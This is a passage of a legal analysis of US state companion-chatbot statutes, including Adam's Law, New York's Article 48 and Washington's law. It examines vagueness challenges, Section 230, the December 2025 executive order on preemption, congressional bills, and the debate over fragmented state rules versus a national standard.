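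The litigation over SB 976 matters for Adam's Law, which borrows SB 976's standard for determining age. NetChoice sued in November 2024, and Techdirt's *NetChoice Sues California Once Again To Block Its Misguided ‘Social Media Addiction’* (2024) called the law obviously unconstitutional. The Ninth Circuit mostly disagreed. It considered the challenge to the age rules premature because they didn't start until 2027, but it blocked a default setting that hid the number of likes on posts seen by minors. Once the age rules take effect, courts will no longer have that reason to postpone a decision.

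The lawsuit over California's 2022 Age-Appropriate Design Code, which covers online services that children are likely to use, bears on other parts of Adam's Law. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked the code's requirement that companies assess and reduce the risk of children seeing harmful content. The risk assessments in Adam's Law look similar, but they concern the operator's own product, not what other people post. The Senate Judiciary Committee notes that in 2026 the same court rejected the claim that the whole code was an impermissible content restriction. Under the Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a challenger must show that a law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones, which makes it hard to strike down a long statute in one suit. Companies may do better by challenging single provisions. A court could then strike down the ban on flattery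 but leave Article 48's ban on promoting suicide in force.

### Are the laws too vague?

A law can also fail because ordinary people can't tell what it prohibits, and courts are stricter about this when a law affects speech. Some of the blocked parts of the design code were too vague. The Senate Judiciary Committee blamed subjective requirements that depended on possible detriment to a child. It thought the advertising limits in Adam's Law avoided this problem because they are clear prohibitions.

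Other parts of Adam's Law are less clear. Its risk assessments cover severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological or emotional harm. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies objected to similar wording in the March draft, arguing that children's emotional resilience varies widely and that companies would have to guess how a hypothetical child would react. Legislators adopted the coalition's suggestion to tie two other harms, privacy intrusions and discrimination, to existing law, but no comparable legal standard exists for emotional harm caused by a conversation.

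Arkansas's Act 901 bans algorithms or design features that could "cause" a user to attempt suicide, develop an eating disorder or become addicted to social media, according to MediaPost's *NetChoice To Court* (2026). A company can't know in advance which feature will have that effect on which person. Most of the techniques listed in Washington's law are easier to recognise, because they are defined by what the chatbot does rather than by how a user later responds.

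"Excessive praise" and "flattery" still leave a lot to judgment. The states would answer that courts routinely apply words such as "excessive" and "reasonable." Washington's purpose requirement also helps against a vagueness challenge, since an operator usually knows whether it designed praise to prolong use. New York's attorney general could reduce Article 48's vagueness by defining flattery in regulations, while in Washington the courts would have to define such terms.

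### Does Section 230 protect operators?

Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act shields online services from liability for content that someone else provides. A social network, for instance, usually isn't liable for a user's defamatory post. The statute also overrides state laws inconsistent with it.

Section 230's protection for hosting other people's content fits companion chatbots poorly, because the operator's own system writes the replies. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023 that AI-generated text goes beyond selecting other people's content and so isn't protected. His remark isn't binding, and the question remains open. An operator's strongest argument would involve a character that a user wrote and published. If the user's description told the character to claim to be human, the operator could blame the user, although its own model would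 still have written that claim.

Most duties in the six statutes don't depend on third-party content. An operator that fails to send a notice, check an age or publish a crisis protocol has broken a duty of its own. Section 230 also became less useful in August 2026, when the Ninth Circuit held that it is a defence to liability and not an immunity from lawsuits. Techdirt considers this a serious loss because Section 230 was valuable mainly for ending weak cases early.

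### The December 2025 executive order

Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* describes Executive Order 14365 as a process to discourage, challenge and potentially preempt state AI laws. Preemption means that federal law displaces state law. An executive order can't do this alone, so Trump's order relies on three other routes:

- An AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department challenges state AI laws in court.
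- The Commerce Department identifies "onerous" state laws, and states that have them risk losing some federal broadband money.
- The president's advisers draft a federal law to override state rules.

The order protects child safety laws only on the third route, where it bars the advisers from proposing to preempt otherwise lawful state protections for children. It doesn't expressly stop the task force from suing over those protections. Adam's Law and Article 48 should qualify as child safety laws. HB 2225, SB 1546, SB 243 and Article 47 also protect adults, so an official could treat their general notices and crisis protocols as unprotected. Commerce also had to flag laws that compel disclosures in violation of the First Amendment, and a hostile official might describe the notices that way.

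The federal government first targeted a different kind of law, Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination. Elon Musk's company xAI sued the state over it on 9 April 2026. Two weeks later the Justice Department moved to join the suit, arguing that the law itself requires discrimination by race and sex. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reports that the executive order named no other state law and that Commerce's list was due by 11 March. The equal protection argument would hardly work against a rule requiring chatbots to disclose that they aren't human.

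Some of xAI's own claims would apply more easily to the companion chatbot laws. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* lists vagueness and an undue burden on interstate commerce among them. The commerce argument is weak here. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states. The chatbot laws also regulate what companies offer to people in the state, wherever the company is based. A judge refused to block AB 2013, California's law on disclosing AI training data, while xAI challenges it. That case was before the Ninth Circuit in the spring.

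### Bills in Congress

Congress can set state laws aside, a power the president lacks, but its best-known attempt to do so for AI laws failed. In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. The administration tried again in March 2026 with a National AI Legislative Framework. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* describes the framework and the executive order as part of the administration's broader stance on state regulation.

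Some members of Congress want stricter rules than the states have. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. In its original form, it would ban AI companions for minors, which none of the six statutes does. It would also require age verification for all users and a notice every 30 minutes. The bill would face the same First Amendment objections as Article 48, and stronger ones, because it would ban minors' conversations with AI companions entirely.

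A federal law's effect on the state laws would depend on its preemption clause. If Congress required a notice at least every three hours, Washington could keep its hourly notice for minors, but if Congress made three hours the only permitted interval, Washington could no longer enforce it. When Governor Hochul signed Article 48 in late October 2026, the Associated Press still described Congress as doing little to regulate AI. Bills that don't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

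### One national standard or different state rules?

The industry's best argument against these laws is the number of different state rules. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states and calls the result "increasingly fragmented". An operator can deal with some differences by following the strictest rule everywhere, as with the notices for adults, but that doesn't always work. In Oregon, clinical best practice may call for the character to ask a suicidal teenager again later whether she is safe, but New York's Article 48 may prohibit that unprompted question. The operator would then need different versions of its crisis protocol, and such costs are hardest on small companies.

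The California Chamber of Commerce's coalition also urged legislators to learn from SB 243 before adding Adam's Law. The advice was sensible in principle, but the coalition wrongly wrote that SB 243 would not take effect until 1 July 2027. That is when its annual reports begin, while its requirements for notices and a crisis protocol had already been in force for more than three months.

The states mainly argue that waiting for Congress has left users without specific protection. Governors concede that the federal government could do more, according to the Associated Press, but several deaths and lawsuits had occurred before any of the six statutes took effect. Different rules can also produce evidence: if Washington requires hourly notices for teenagers and California lets operators choose the interval, researchers can compare the results, which they could not do under a single untested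 national rule.

Companies would still be subject to state law if Congress overrode only laws written for AI. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* reports that the eight attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October relied on general laws against unfair and deceptive practices. Those laws don't specify how often an operator must send a notice or what a crisis referral must contain, so companies' duties would be less predictable than under the chatbot statutes. A moratorium would remove the state chatbot rules without replacing them, while a national standard with its own rules would answer much of the industry's complaint.
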